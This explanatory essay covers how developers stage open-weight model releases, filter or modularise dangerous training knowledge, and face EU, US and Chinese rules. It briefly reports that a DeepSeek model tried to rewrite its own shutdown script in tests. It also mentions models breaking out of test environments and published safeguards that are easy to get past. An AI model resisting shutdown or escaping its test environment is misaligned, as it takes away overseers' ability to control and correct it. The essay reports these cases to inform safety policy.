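OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes during 2019, starting with the smallest. Larger versions wrote coherent text more reliably, so this order let the company watch how people used a less capable version before it published the next. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own account, gives the schedule.

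| Month | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | An announcement of all four sizes |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four sizes, to help people build detectors |
| August | 774 million | A first report on the model's effects |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report |

OpenAI also let four research institutions study the model under a legal agreement or through a protected interface. Researchers at Cornell University tested how susceptible people were to disinformation generated by the model, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute looked at how extremists might use it. The universities of Oregon and Texas studied bias and detection. Each agreement took a long time to negotiate.

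Meanwhile, OpenAI monitored public forums for signs of misuse. Some people discussed misuse, apparently because of the press coverage in February, but most of that discussion had died down by mid-May. They seemed to know little about machine learning, and OpenAI found almost no evidence of real misuse. It acknowledged that it could not see what governments or skilled criminal groups were doing.

While OpenAI delayed releasing the largest version of GPT-2, a student in Munich replicated the model but decided against publishing it after talking to researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that this was possible. OpenAI concluded that withholding the largest version would not stop a motivated person for long.

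The nine-month staged release of GPT-2 produced useful information, but it doesn't show that the delay prevented any harm, since GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous. OpenAI also published weights at every step, so it could not reverse any of them. Later staged releases can avoid this weakness by starting with hosted access.

OpenAI chose its own partners, which may discourage criticism. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access. Testers could then publish unflattering results without fearing that the developer would cut off their access, and the board could pick people who would use the model in ways the developer had not thought of.

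### GLM-5.3's two weeks

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 as a hosted model and said it would publish the weights about two weeks later, after finishing safety tests and strengthening the safeguards. Selected security partners used the model in controlled environments, and Z.ai reserved its most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. Baptista and Chen quoted Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, who said he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly delaying weights for safety reasons. The weights appeared on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article for IT professionals.

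Two weeks is long enough to run many automated tests and to retrain the model to refuse some requests. It is too short to fix most software flaws, judging by how few of those found by Project Glasswing had been fixed by maintainers after two months. It is also short for research on wider effects, which Solaiman says generally takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years.

Z.ai could enforce some of its safeguards only while it hosted the model. The company described systems that screened risky requests and monitored the model's work, but these run alongside the model, and people who download the weights can leave them out. Refusal training comes with the weights, but Fasano and colleagues still found the published model's safeguards easy to get past. Axios reported that Z.ai had acknowledged it would lose control over how people changed or used the model.

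According to KIberblick, outsiders cannot judge what the two-week delay achieved. Z.ai gave an approximate release date before it had finished testing, which makes the delay look more like a waiting period than a test the model could fail. The delay still set a useful precedent, because a company known for quick releases accepted hacking ability as a reason to wait.

Z.ai also used the licence to reduce risk. The smaller Flash version has an MIT licence, while the full GLM-5.3 has its own, which is close to MIT's but adds one condition. Companies that sell access to models and have group revenue above $10 billion in any 12 months must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use. noze's *GLM-5.3* points out that this keeps the licence outside the Open Source Initiative's definition, since Z.ai decides what the review covers. The condition could improve monitoring at the largest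 hosting companies, but it does nothing about smaller hosts or private copies. By 2 September people had downloaded the full model more than 94,000 times, and volunteers had already published compressed versions.

### The most open option the evidence supports

Thinking Machines Lab proposes releasing models in stages, starting with hosted access and possibly ending with public weights. At each stage, the developer would choose the most open option that the evidence supports, then use what it learns to decide on the next step.

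The rule depends on whether the model is safe, even after someone has removed its guardrails, and whether the world is ready for it. Readiness means that organisations can repair their systems early and catch attacks in progress, and that researchers have built good defensive tools. A model that fails the test could therefore pass six months later without changing, if these defences have improved.

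Thinking Machines Lab recognises that people can build defences against a capable model only by working with one, but that each extension of access also reaches more people who might misuse it. Widening access in stages helps if the stages move quickly, because what defenders learn from one model loses its value if a much stronger one comes out before they can apply it.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly argues for tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety instead of ideology or precedent. Neither proposal specifies how much evidence is enough, so a cautious developer and an impatient one could both follow Thinking Machines Lab's rule sincerely and release the same model a year apart. The rule constrains developers more if they write down, before testing starts, which findings would stop each step.

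### An example schedule

Suppose a company has finished a model that writes working attacks about as well as the best closed models, and it wants to publish the weights. Its schedule might look like this.

| Weeks | Who gets access | What they do | What would stop the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Staff, a government testing body and outside specialists | Measure the model with and without its safeguards | The model breaks out of its test environment, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026 |
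| 5–10 | About 200 vetted software maintainers and infrastructure operators | Find and repair flaws in their own systems | Testers can still get past the filters planned for the public version |
| 11–16 | The public, through a filtered API with hosted fine-tuning | Build products, while the company watches for misuse | Altered versions can take over well-defended networks, or most of the serious flaws remain unrepaired |
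| 17–20 | Approved researchers and hosting companies, by gated download | Check the company's tests and prepare their own monitoring | The recipients find a danger that the company missed |
| 21 onwards | Everyone | Download, change and share the weights | Nothing can reverse this step |

The company applies its strictest test at the end of week 16, when it decides whether to start a gated download. Weights shared this way can leak quickly, as the first LLaMA's did, so the company should go ahead only if it could accept the weights becoming public the next day.

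A company can stop at any stage. If tests show that altered versions of the model can take over well-defended networks, the public keeps the filtered API and the maintainers keep their fuller access. The company can test again when defences have improved.

Delaying the release of a model's weights does less to prevent misuse once a competitor publishes similar weights, because criminals can use those instead. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones in hacking by about four to seven months. GLM-5.3's weights came out less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish without human help.

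A simple calculation shows the effect. Suppose the vetted maintainers find N serious flaws at the start and repair a fixed share, r, of the remaining ones each week. The number left after t weeks is:

N × (1 − r)ᵗ

The relevant t is the shorter of the company's own delay and the time until a rival publishes similar weights. The table assumes 1,000 flaws and a rival release in week 20.

| The company waits | Share repaired each week | Flaws left when criminals get such a model |
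|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 5% | About 900 |
| 20 weeks | 5% | About 360 |
| 30 weeks | 5% | About 360, because the rival published in week 20 |
| 20 weeks | 10% | About 120 |

Waiting 20 weeks instead of two protects many systems, but waiting another ten adds no protection. Doubling the speed of repair does more than any further delay. A company that wants its staged release to work should therefore pay for repairs as well as access. The 5% repair rate is also optimistic compared with Project Glasswing, and the last flaws would probably take longest to fix.

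A company can only guess when a rival will publish its model, and that guess can become an excuse to hurry. If every company hurries because it expects others to publish soon, they will all publish soon. A company whose open models are well ahead of its competitors' has less reason to hurry, because its own release may be the one that others are preparing for.

This kind of delay suits software better than biology. In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic warned that defending against an engineered virus would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into production. A 20-week delay would end long before such a defence was ready. Changing the information the model contains is more promising for biology.

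### Filtering the training data

Teaching a finished model to refuse leaves the dangerous knowledge in its weights, and further training can bring it back out. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make the safeguards survive such changes. In one method, called circuit breaking, developers train adapters that scramble the model's activations only when it processes dangerous material. Earlier research found that people could undo the existing methods in at most several hundred fine-tuning steps, each a small update to the weights.

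Filtering removes the dangerous text before pretraining, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. Each model saw 550 billion tokens. The filter had two stages:

1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on risky biology. A program then searched all the training data for them. About 92% of documents contained too few of the terms to raise concern and went straight through.
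2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, judged the rest by their meaning.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the keywords flagged, which was 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of the data for a final stage. Adding the classifier to the final stage kept nearly half of the flagged documents there, reducing the share removed to 5.0%. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 accelerators, which would cost less than $9,000 at $3 per accelerator-hour.

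O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers would score 46% on these questions, compared with an expected 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. It also used a harder format that never presented the choices side by side.

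In the harder format, the filtered models did no better than chance, and they did no measurably worse on general tests. The team then fine-tuned them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of scientific text on the missing subject. Their scores stayed low, and they resisted the training more than ten times as long as models protected only by methods applied after pretraining.

The team also fine-tuned its models on harmless encyclopedia text, as an ordinary developer might. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge. For people who adapt models, this result matters more than the previous one. If the Peruvian group used Quechua text to train a model protected by circuit breaking, it might remove the protection without noticing. This would be much less likely with a filtered model.

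The method has limits. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not much training for someone with the equipment and skill. They think good data would be harder to get, since the questions and documents used in the study cost over $200,000 to make. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information that someone gave them, though a person who already has that information needs the model less. Adding circuit breaking reduced this problem, but none of the defences held against every combination of attacks.

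The study also provides little evidence about the largest models. Its models were small, handled only text and were not trained as chatbots. The questions tested factual knowledge, not laboratory skill.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had filtered the pretraining data of its open-weight model, gpt-oss, for harmful content, especially on biosecurity. The filter evidently did not remove all of the model's knowledge of biology, since the version OpenAI altered for its worst-case study still scored higher than o3 on one biology test. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much difference the filter made, because they have no unfiltered copy of the same model for comparison.

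### Keeping risky knowledge in a removable part

Filtering produces one model with one fixed set of knowledge. A developer that also wanted a version for vetted virologists would have to pay for pretraining a second time. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe a cheaper way, which the company AE Studio developed with Anthropic. It is called GRAM, short for Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules, and works as follows:

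1. Before training, the developer adds a small group of extra units to every layer of the network for each risky subject. Each group is a module.
2. When the model reads ordinary text, training changes its general weights as usual.
3. When it reads virology text, it uses both the general weights and the virology module to predict the next token, but training mostly changes the module.
4. After training, the developer can delete the module, and most of what the model learned about virology goes with it.

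With four risky subjects, each switched on or off, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model.

Roland and colleagues first tried this on two million simple children's stories labelled by topic. When they deleted the module for a topic such as aliens, the model performed almost exactly like one that had never read those stories. They then trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of ordinary text, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a module removed the model's knowledge of that subject nearly as well as filtering the subject out of the training data, and general performance hardly changed.

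The scores compare each model with one trained on everything. A score of 0.5 on virology means a model predicts virology text only as well as the comparison model did halfway through its training. On this measure, removing the module worked better as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. In absolute terms, though, larger models were better at the removed subject than smaller ones, so a big enough model might be dangerously capable in that subject even without the module.

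Retraining the missing knowledge into a model was about as hard with GRAM as with filtering. An "unlearning" method applied to a finished model did much worse, since fine-tuning restored most of the knowledge. GRAM did better than filtering when the team removed the labels from half the training data, because unlabelled virology text still tended to end up in the virology module. This is encouraging because nobody can label the whole internet accurately.

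A developer could combine this method with open release by publishing the weights without the virology module and offering the complete model, on its own computers, to vetted laboratories. Anthropic's July statement named modular training among the methods that might make open-weight models safer. The developer would have to guard the module closely, though. The module is much smaller than the whole model and designed to fit it exactly, so a leak could undo the protection for every public copy.

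No one has shown that GRAM works on a frontier model. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used it in any Claude model and may never do so. The experiments measured how well models predicted text, not what people could do with the models. Roland and colleagues have not yet worked out how to train such a model to follow instructions.

### Why this suits biology better than hacking

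Both methods work best when the dangerous knowledge is specialised. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering succeeds with precise facts from a small part of the training data. It has worked less well against general tendencies. When other teams filtered out toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate.

Detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses fits this description fairly well. A model can be good at writing, mathematics or school biology without it. The separation isn't perfect, because someone planning an attack could also use general skills such as designing experiments and interpreting results, which no filter would remove.

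Hacking ability is much harder to separate from programming ability, because a model that can analyze how a program works can often find how it fails. Removing text about cyberattacks from the training data would leave all of the ordinary code from which the model learned to program, and removing that code too would make the model useless to most of the developers who want it.

Cleaner pretraining data could hardly have prevented GLM-5.3's gains in writing cyberattacks. The model has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of its improvement came from later training. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai rewarded the model for finding flaws. Z.ai had not set out to make it so much better at exploiting them, but its score for writing attacks more than doubled. On the page where it published the weights, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai wrote that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected".

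GRAM removed cybersecurity text from a model about as well as it removed virology. But a model that is bad at predicting security articles may still learn to attack software by practising on code. Anthropic accepts that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them. To limit hacking, developers will probably have to rely on staged access, faster repairs and changes to what they reward during later training.

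### What the precautions cost outsiders

Delays affect some people more than others. Under the example schedule, the Peruvian group could try the model in Quechua and start collecting better examples from week 11, but it could not add Quechua tokens or work with its private interviews until week 21. That wait would be a nuisance for a project that will run for years, but it could take up most of the time a student has for a thesis. A two-week delay, as with GLM-5.3, would matter little to either of them.

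Security workers without vetted access can lose more during the hosted stages. KIberblick mentions an open-source maintainer who asked a commercial AI model to analyse a flaw in their own software and was refused. A maintainer in that position needs help while the flaw is still open, and weights released five months later come too late. This is a reason to make maintainers among the first to receive vetted access, including those who work alone and have no institution to vouch for them.

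Filtering permanently removes knowledge from the model for every user. A vaccine researcher would get poor information from it about the viruses that matter most. The weakness O'Brien and colleagues found helps here, because the model can still use relevant papers that the researcher gives it. Modular training would offer more, but only to people who pass the developer's vetting and can send their work to its computers.

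Filtering could harm small languages in another way. A keyword filter that drops one English article on epidemics leaves thousands of others, but dropping one Quechua health leaflet because of a few borrowed medical words may remove a noticeable part of all the Quechua medical writing online. A classifier trained mostly on English might not correct the mistake. O'Brien and colleagues did not test this, but a developer could easily check by counting the documents its filter removes in each language.

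Filtering can also make a model harder to study. Even a fully open developer has reason not to publish a collection of everything it considered too dangerous to train on. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but, as a precaution, withheld the text they had filtered out. Companies tend to disclose much less. Stella Biderman, who worked on the study, told Fortune that they keep their pretraining methods secret for competitive reasons and because of copyright risks. Outsiders then cannot check whether a filter missed something dangerous or removed too much. Few can run the experiment themselves, because testing a filter properly requires pretraining a model from scratch.

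For most people who want to build on a model, a narrow filter is still the lightest of these restrictions. It doesn't make them wait or ask permission, and their own fine-tuning is unlikely to break it. But the developer has to decide on the filter before pretraining, usually long before anyone outside the company knows the model exists.

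## Who decides on a release, and under what rules

Companies mostly set their own rules for releasing models. Under a policy that DeepSeek published on 3 December 2026, the company decides separately whether to host a model and whether to publish its weights, so it may approve a model for hosting but not for open release. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company will compare each candidate with the best open model and with leading closed ones. About a week before the policy came out, Concordia AI had found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the provider's filters on, and in 40% with them off. People who download the weights do not get those filters, so it makes sense to decide on hosting and weight release separately.

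Many of the people affected by a release decision have no say in it. A hospital that criminals attack with a published model never agreed to the model's release, and the Peruvian group has no vote when a company keeps a useful model closed. Withholding a model works only if every developer does it, so a single developer can override the others by publishing. Suppose ten developers each have an equally dangerous model, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With 20 developers, it is 88%. Philosophers use the term "unilateralist's curse" for this problem, in which the least cautious developer ends up deciding for everyone.

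### Public decisions and the incumbents' advantage

The case for a public decision is that a developer's staff have no special authority on how much danger the public should accept in return for cheaper software, even though they understand the model better than anyone. Their employer also has a financial stake in the answer. Governments already decide such questions for medicines and aircraft. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reported that Anthropic has proposed a regulator like the US Federal Aviation Administration to screen advanced models before release.

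A citizens' panel could not examine every model, because it would need months, and in that time open models can catch up with the closed ones that worried people. The panel could instead set limits in advance, such as that nobody should publish a model that lets an amateur take over a clinic's network. Technical staff would then test whether a model crosses the limit. The panel should also hear from people who would lose out if a release were refused, since their losses are easier to overlook than a possible disaster. A government that acts by sudden order, as the United States did when it cut off Anthropic's models in June, does not deliberate in this way.

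The main objection to licensing is that it protects the companies that can afford it. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), from the research institute Stanford HAI, warned that licensing and liability rules would fall hardest on open developers even if they applied equally to everyone. If the law made developers liable for whatever their models and derivatives produce, open developers, unlike those that host their models, would be responsible for changes they could not see or prevent.

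Fixed costs have a similar effect. A compulsory review costing $1 million would equal at most 1% of what a leading model costs to develop, but about 4% of the computing allocation for Apertus and 145 times what Luo and colleagues spent on training their small model.

Exempting weaker models removes most of this burden. It does not help a newcomer that wants to publish a frontier model, and established companies will lobby over where the limit is set. A limit based on computing power also misses some harms. Stanford HAI pointed out that the image models people used to make sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults needed far less computing power than the models that licensing proposals targeted. The objection is therefore strong against a general licence but much weaker against a test for the few most capable models, especially if a public body pays for the test.

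No national regulator can bind developers abroad. Hall interviewed Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, for *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. Stoica doubted that restricting American developers would keep comparable models from malicious people elsewhere. He also questioned leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies.

### The European exemption

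The EU AI Act covers developers that offer general-purpose models in the European Union, wherever the developers are based. Article 53 gives them four main duties:

- keep technical documentation for regulators
- give information to companies that build on the model
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content

Developers are exempt from the first two if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. The copyright policy and the summary remain compulsory.

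Many open-weight models do not qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemptions because of their licences. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 rule out terms that limit use to research or restrict users above a certain size. Llama 2's licence would fail because of its 700-million-user threshold, and the full GLM-5.3's licence would probably fail because of its security review.

The exemption ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate a model below that line. Developers can estimate their position with a common rule of thumb:

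training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, which is below the threshold. Training it on 30 trillion tokens would exceed the threshold. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those parameters count. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion per token, so training it on about 16 trillion tokens would reach the threshold.

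A developer above the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, including by attacking it, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act does not forbid the developer from publishing the weights. But the developer must manage risks it can no longer control once the weights are public, so it has to do most of this work before publishing.

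People who adapt a model have far fewer obligations. Under the guidelines, someone who alters a model counts as the provider of a new one only if the change uses more than about a third of the computation used to train the original. The Peruvian group's fine-tuning would use a tiny fraction of that.

### American rules

In late July 2026, the United States had no general requirement to test a model before release. Anthropic asked for one then, and noted that the Trump administration had moved in that direction in the preceding months. CAISI, the government's testing centre, examines open models, including foreign ones, but Moonshot AI did not need its approval to publish Kimi K3. The government can still act against a hosted model after its release, as it did with its June order to Anthropic.

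US states have their own rules. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and requires their developers to publish a report on each new model when they release it.

Other federal restrictions have applied to buyers. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). A company that sells software to those agencies therefore needs to know which base model its product contains.

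### China's draft export list

China's rules are the most recent and the least settled. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Their announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), invited comments until 15 November. It also immediately required exporters to register before transferring a listed technology abroad or licensing it for use there, even if they had already begun the export. This requirement lasts until the revised list takes effect.

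A ministry spokesperson explained the treatment of models in an interview that CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) carried in full.

| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Offers a restricted model abroad through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| Installs a restricted model on computers abroad | Needs a licence, which may be automatic on the company's own cloud |
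| Publishes AI technology as open source | Automatic licence, with approval almost as soon as the company reports the export |
| Uses technology that is already public through open release or academic papers | Outside the controls |

Open release is thus treated leniently, though the company still has to report it. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account affiliated with state television announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed the registration.

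The easy treatment may not extend to every model. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws with AI. A model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 can both generate malicious code and find software flaws. The spokesperson did not say whether publishing such a model would count as exporting the banned technology, and exporters have to judge for themselves whether an item needs registration. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would also cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data.

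China could tighten these rules quickly. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argued in August that the government could stop open releases at any time and had evidently judged the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. Open models brought Chinese companies users, investors and goodwill abroad. Webster doubted that fear of dissidents would change the government's mind, since it already watches the domestic internet closely, but thought that cyberattacks on Chinese interests might. The October draft's attention to malicious code fits that prediction.

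### The American dispute of July 2026

On 16 July Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. Four days later Axios reported that American officials were again considering ways to keep companies from using Chinese models. A Chinese retelling of the report, Guancha's *中国AI放大招后，美政府被曝要下黑手* (2026), lists measures that officials had considered the year before:

- putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations subject to trade restrictions
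- issuing security warnings to discourage companies from using their models
- letting companies use Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for leaked data
- writing rules against Chinese open models under powers meant for protecting supply chains

One anonymous source, who did not name the laboratory, claimed that a leading AI laboratory or its allies proposed a ban on open models every three to five months. Officials who feared a ban would hurt innovation had stopped the most recent proposal.

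Some of these measures would have achieved little. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) described the Entity List as a way to block American access to a laboratory's technology. But Z.ai was already on the list under its former name, Zhipu, and Hugging Face could still use Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in that same month.

On 24 July a large group of companies replied with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own, and keep expensive models for problems that need them. They also argued that customers could protect their data and avoid depending on one supplier. The signatories accepted that developers lose control of published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace, but said that closed models can also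 fail or be breached without outsiders being able to tell, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They asked the government to give researchers more computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

The letter never mentions China, although Chinese models were the ones at risk. A signatory could therefore support it while favouring limits on Chinese models.

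Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, and Anthropic did not. On Monday 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement opposing a ban. His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful models and use them for conquest or repression. Such a government could keep those models secret, so it hardly mattered what American businesses downloaded. His second fear was misuse by attackers, whom a ban on businesses would not affect because, he wrote, "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

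Amodei asked for three other measures: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, acting against industrial-scale distillation of rivals' models, and compulsory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He thought the testing would need China's participation to be effective. He disputed the letter's confidence that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access favours defenders.

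The two sides were closer than the coverage suggested. The signatories also accepted legal action against unlawful extraction from closed models, though they defended ordinary distillation as a normal technique. The two sides differed mainly over compulsory testing, which could delay or prevent an open release. Amodei's statement did not specify what should happen to a model that failed.

Everyone involved had money at stake.

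| Party | Position | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD | Signed the letter | Sell chips to anyone who runs a model |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Signed | Rent out the machines on which customers run open models |
| DoorDash | Signed | Uses cheap Chinese open models |
| OpenAI, Google | Signed late | Sell closed models, which free ones undercut, but also publish open ones |
| Anthropic | Opposed both a ban and parts of the letter | Sells closed models; its measures would slow down cheap Chinese rivals |

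David Sacks, a White House adviser, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models* (2026) had noted that a block could benefit OpenAI and Anthropic, so Anthropic's opposition to the ban counts in its favour. Its case for the other measures still needs to be checked on its merits, though Amodei's point about businesses and criminals holds regardless of who makes it.

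### The House chairs' report

On 20 November, two Republican committee chairs in the House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino of New York and John Moolenaar of Michigan, published the findings of an investigation into the same question that they had begun in April. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese models with equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which small American telephone companies kept buying after warnings in 2012 because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove such equipment. The chairs expect models to be harder to remove, because people can rename them, adapt them and build them into other products.

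The comparison is only partly convincing, since people starting new projects have switched base models quickly. But a finished product is harder to change, as the chairs say, and ordinary tests may miss behaviour that a developer has hidden in a model. The report also describes an attack on several South Korean banks in September and October, in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. The debate over open models had lacked a case of this kind. But it does not support restrictions on business use, since the attacker was not a customer of any approved software.

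Garbarino and Moolenaar made 12 recommendations, which have no legal force. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several, including a "bill of materials" that shows which models a product contains, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. Amodei's objection to a general ban does not rule out these narrower limits, because they address the danger that a model itself behaves badly inside an important system.

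The chairs also want an American open-weight initiative. Congress had advanced a bill in September to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposed that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to American laboratories whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety, and pay only on delivery. Hedlin also suggested that closed laboratories sell American open ones the right to distil their models. This would give users a replacement for Chinese models, which a ban alone would not, and American model developers would profit too.

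### Countries that depend on others' models

Most countries have little influence over these decisions. The American order in June cut off Anthropic's foreign users, and AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that Chinese officials had discussed limiting foreign access to China's best models. Either government could cut off a ministry in Lima from a hosted model.

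India has made this problem part of its policy. Its AI Impact Summit in 2026 had a working group on democratising AI, which aimed to spread access to basic AI resources and strengthen cooperation among developing countries. Chandola and Sarma (2026), in *Democratising AI: Towards Open, Decentralised AI Ecosystems*, a volume from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, write that the government wants to prevent monopolies and keep users from being locked in to one supplier. The government's model is India's public digital infrastructure, such as its identity and payment systems. The state pays for a shared platform with computing power, good datasets and common standards, and companies and citizens build on it.

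This approach reduces dependence without requiring consent from anyone abroad. India can fund data in its own languages whatever Washington or Beijing decides. But it needs foreign base models until it can train competitive ones itself, and a platform gives it no say in whether a foreign company publishes a dangerous model or stops publishing useful ones. China is offering some countries easier terms. Its commerce ministry promised more help with technology exports for joint projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. That could widen access, but it would also give China more influence over who gets it.

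### What to check before a release

A developer has to answer different questions in each place, and one that offers its model worldwide may have to answer all of them.

| Jurisdiction | Questions before publishing |
|---|---|
| European Union | Did training use more than 10²⁵ operations? Do the licence terms qualify as open source? Are the copyright policy and the training summary ready? |
| United States | Has federal testing become compulsory since July 2026? Does California or another state require a report? Will federal agencies or their contractors use the model, and is its base model Chinese? |
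| China | Does the release involve a listed technology, and has the company registered it? Has the final list replaced the draft? Could the model's hacking skills fall under the ban on malicious code? |

Developers of derivative models also have to check where their base model came from. If the Peruvian group built on Qwen, it could serve clinics in Peru without breaking these American rules, but an American aid contractor might have to refuse its chatbot. The group should also keep its own copy of the original weights and licence, in case the next version comes with different terms.

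These checks go out of date quickly, so a developer that clears a release in January but uploads the files in April should repeat the checks first.
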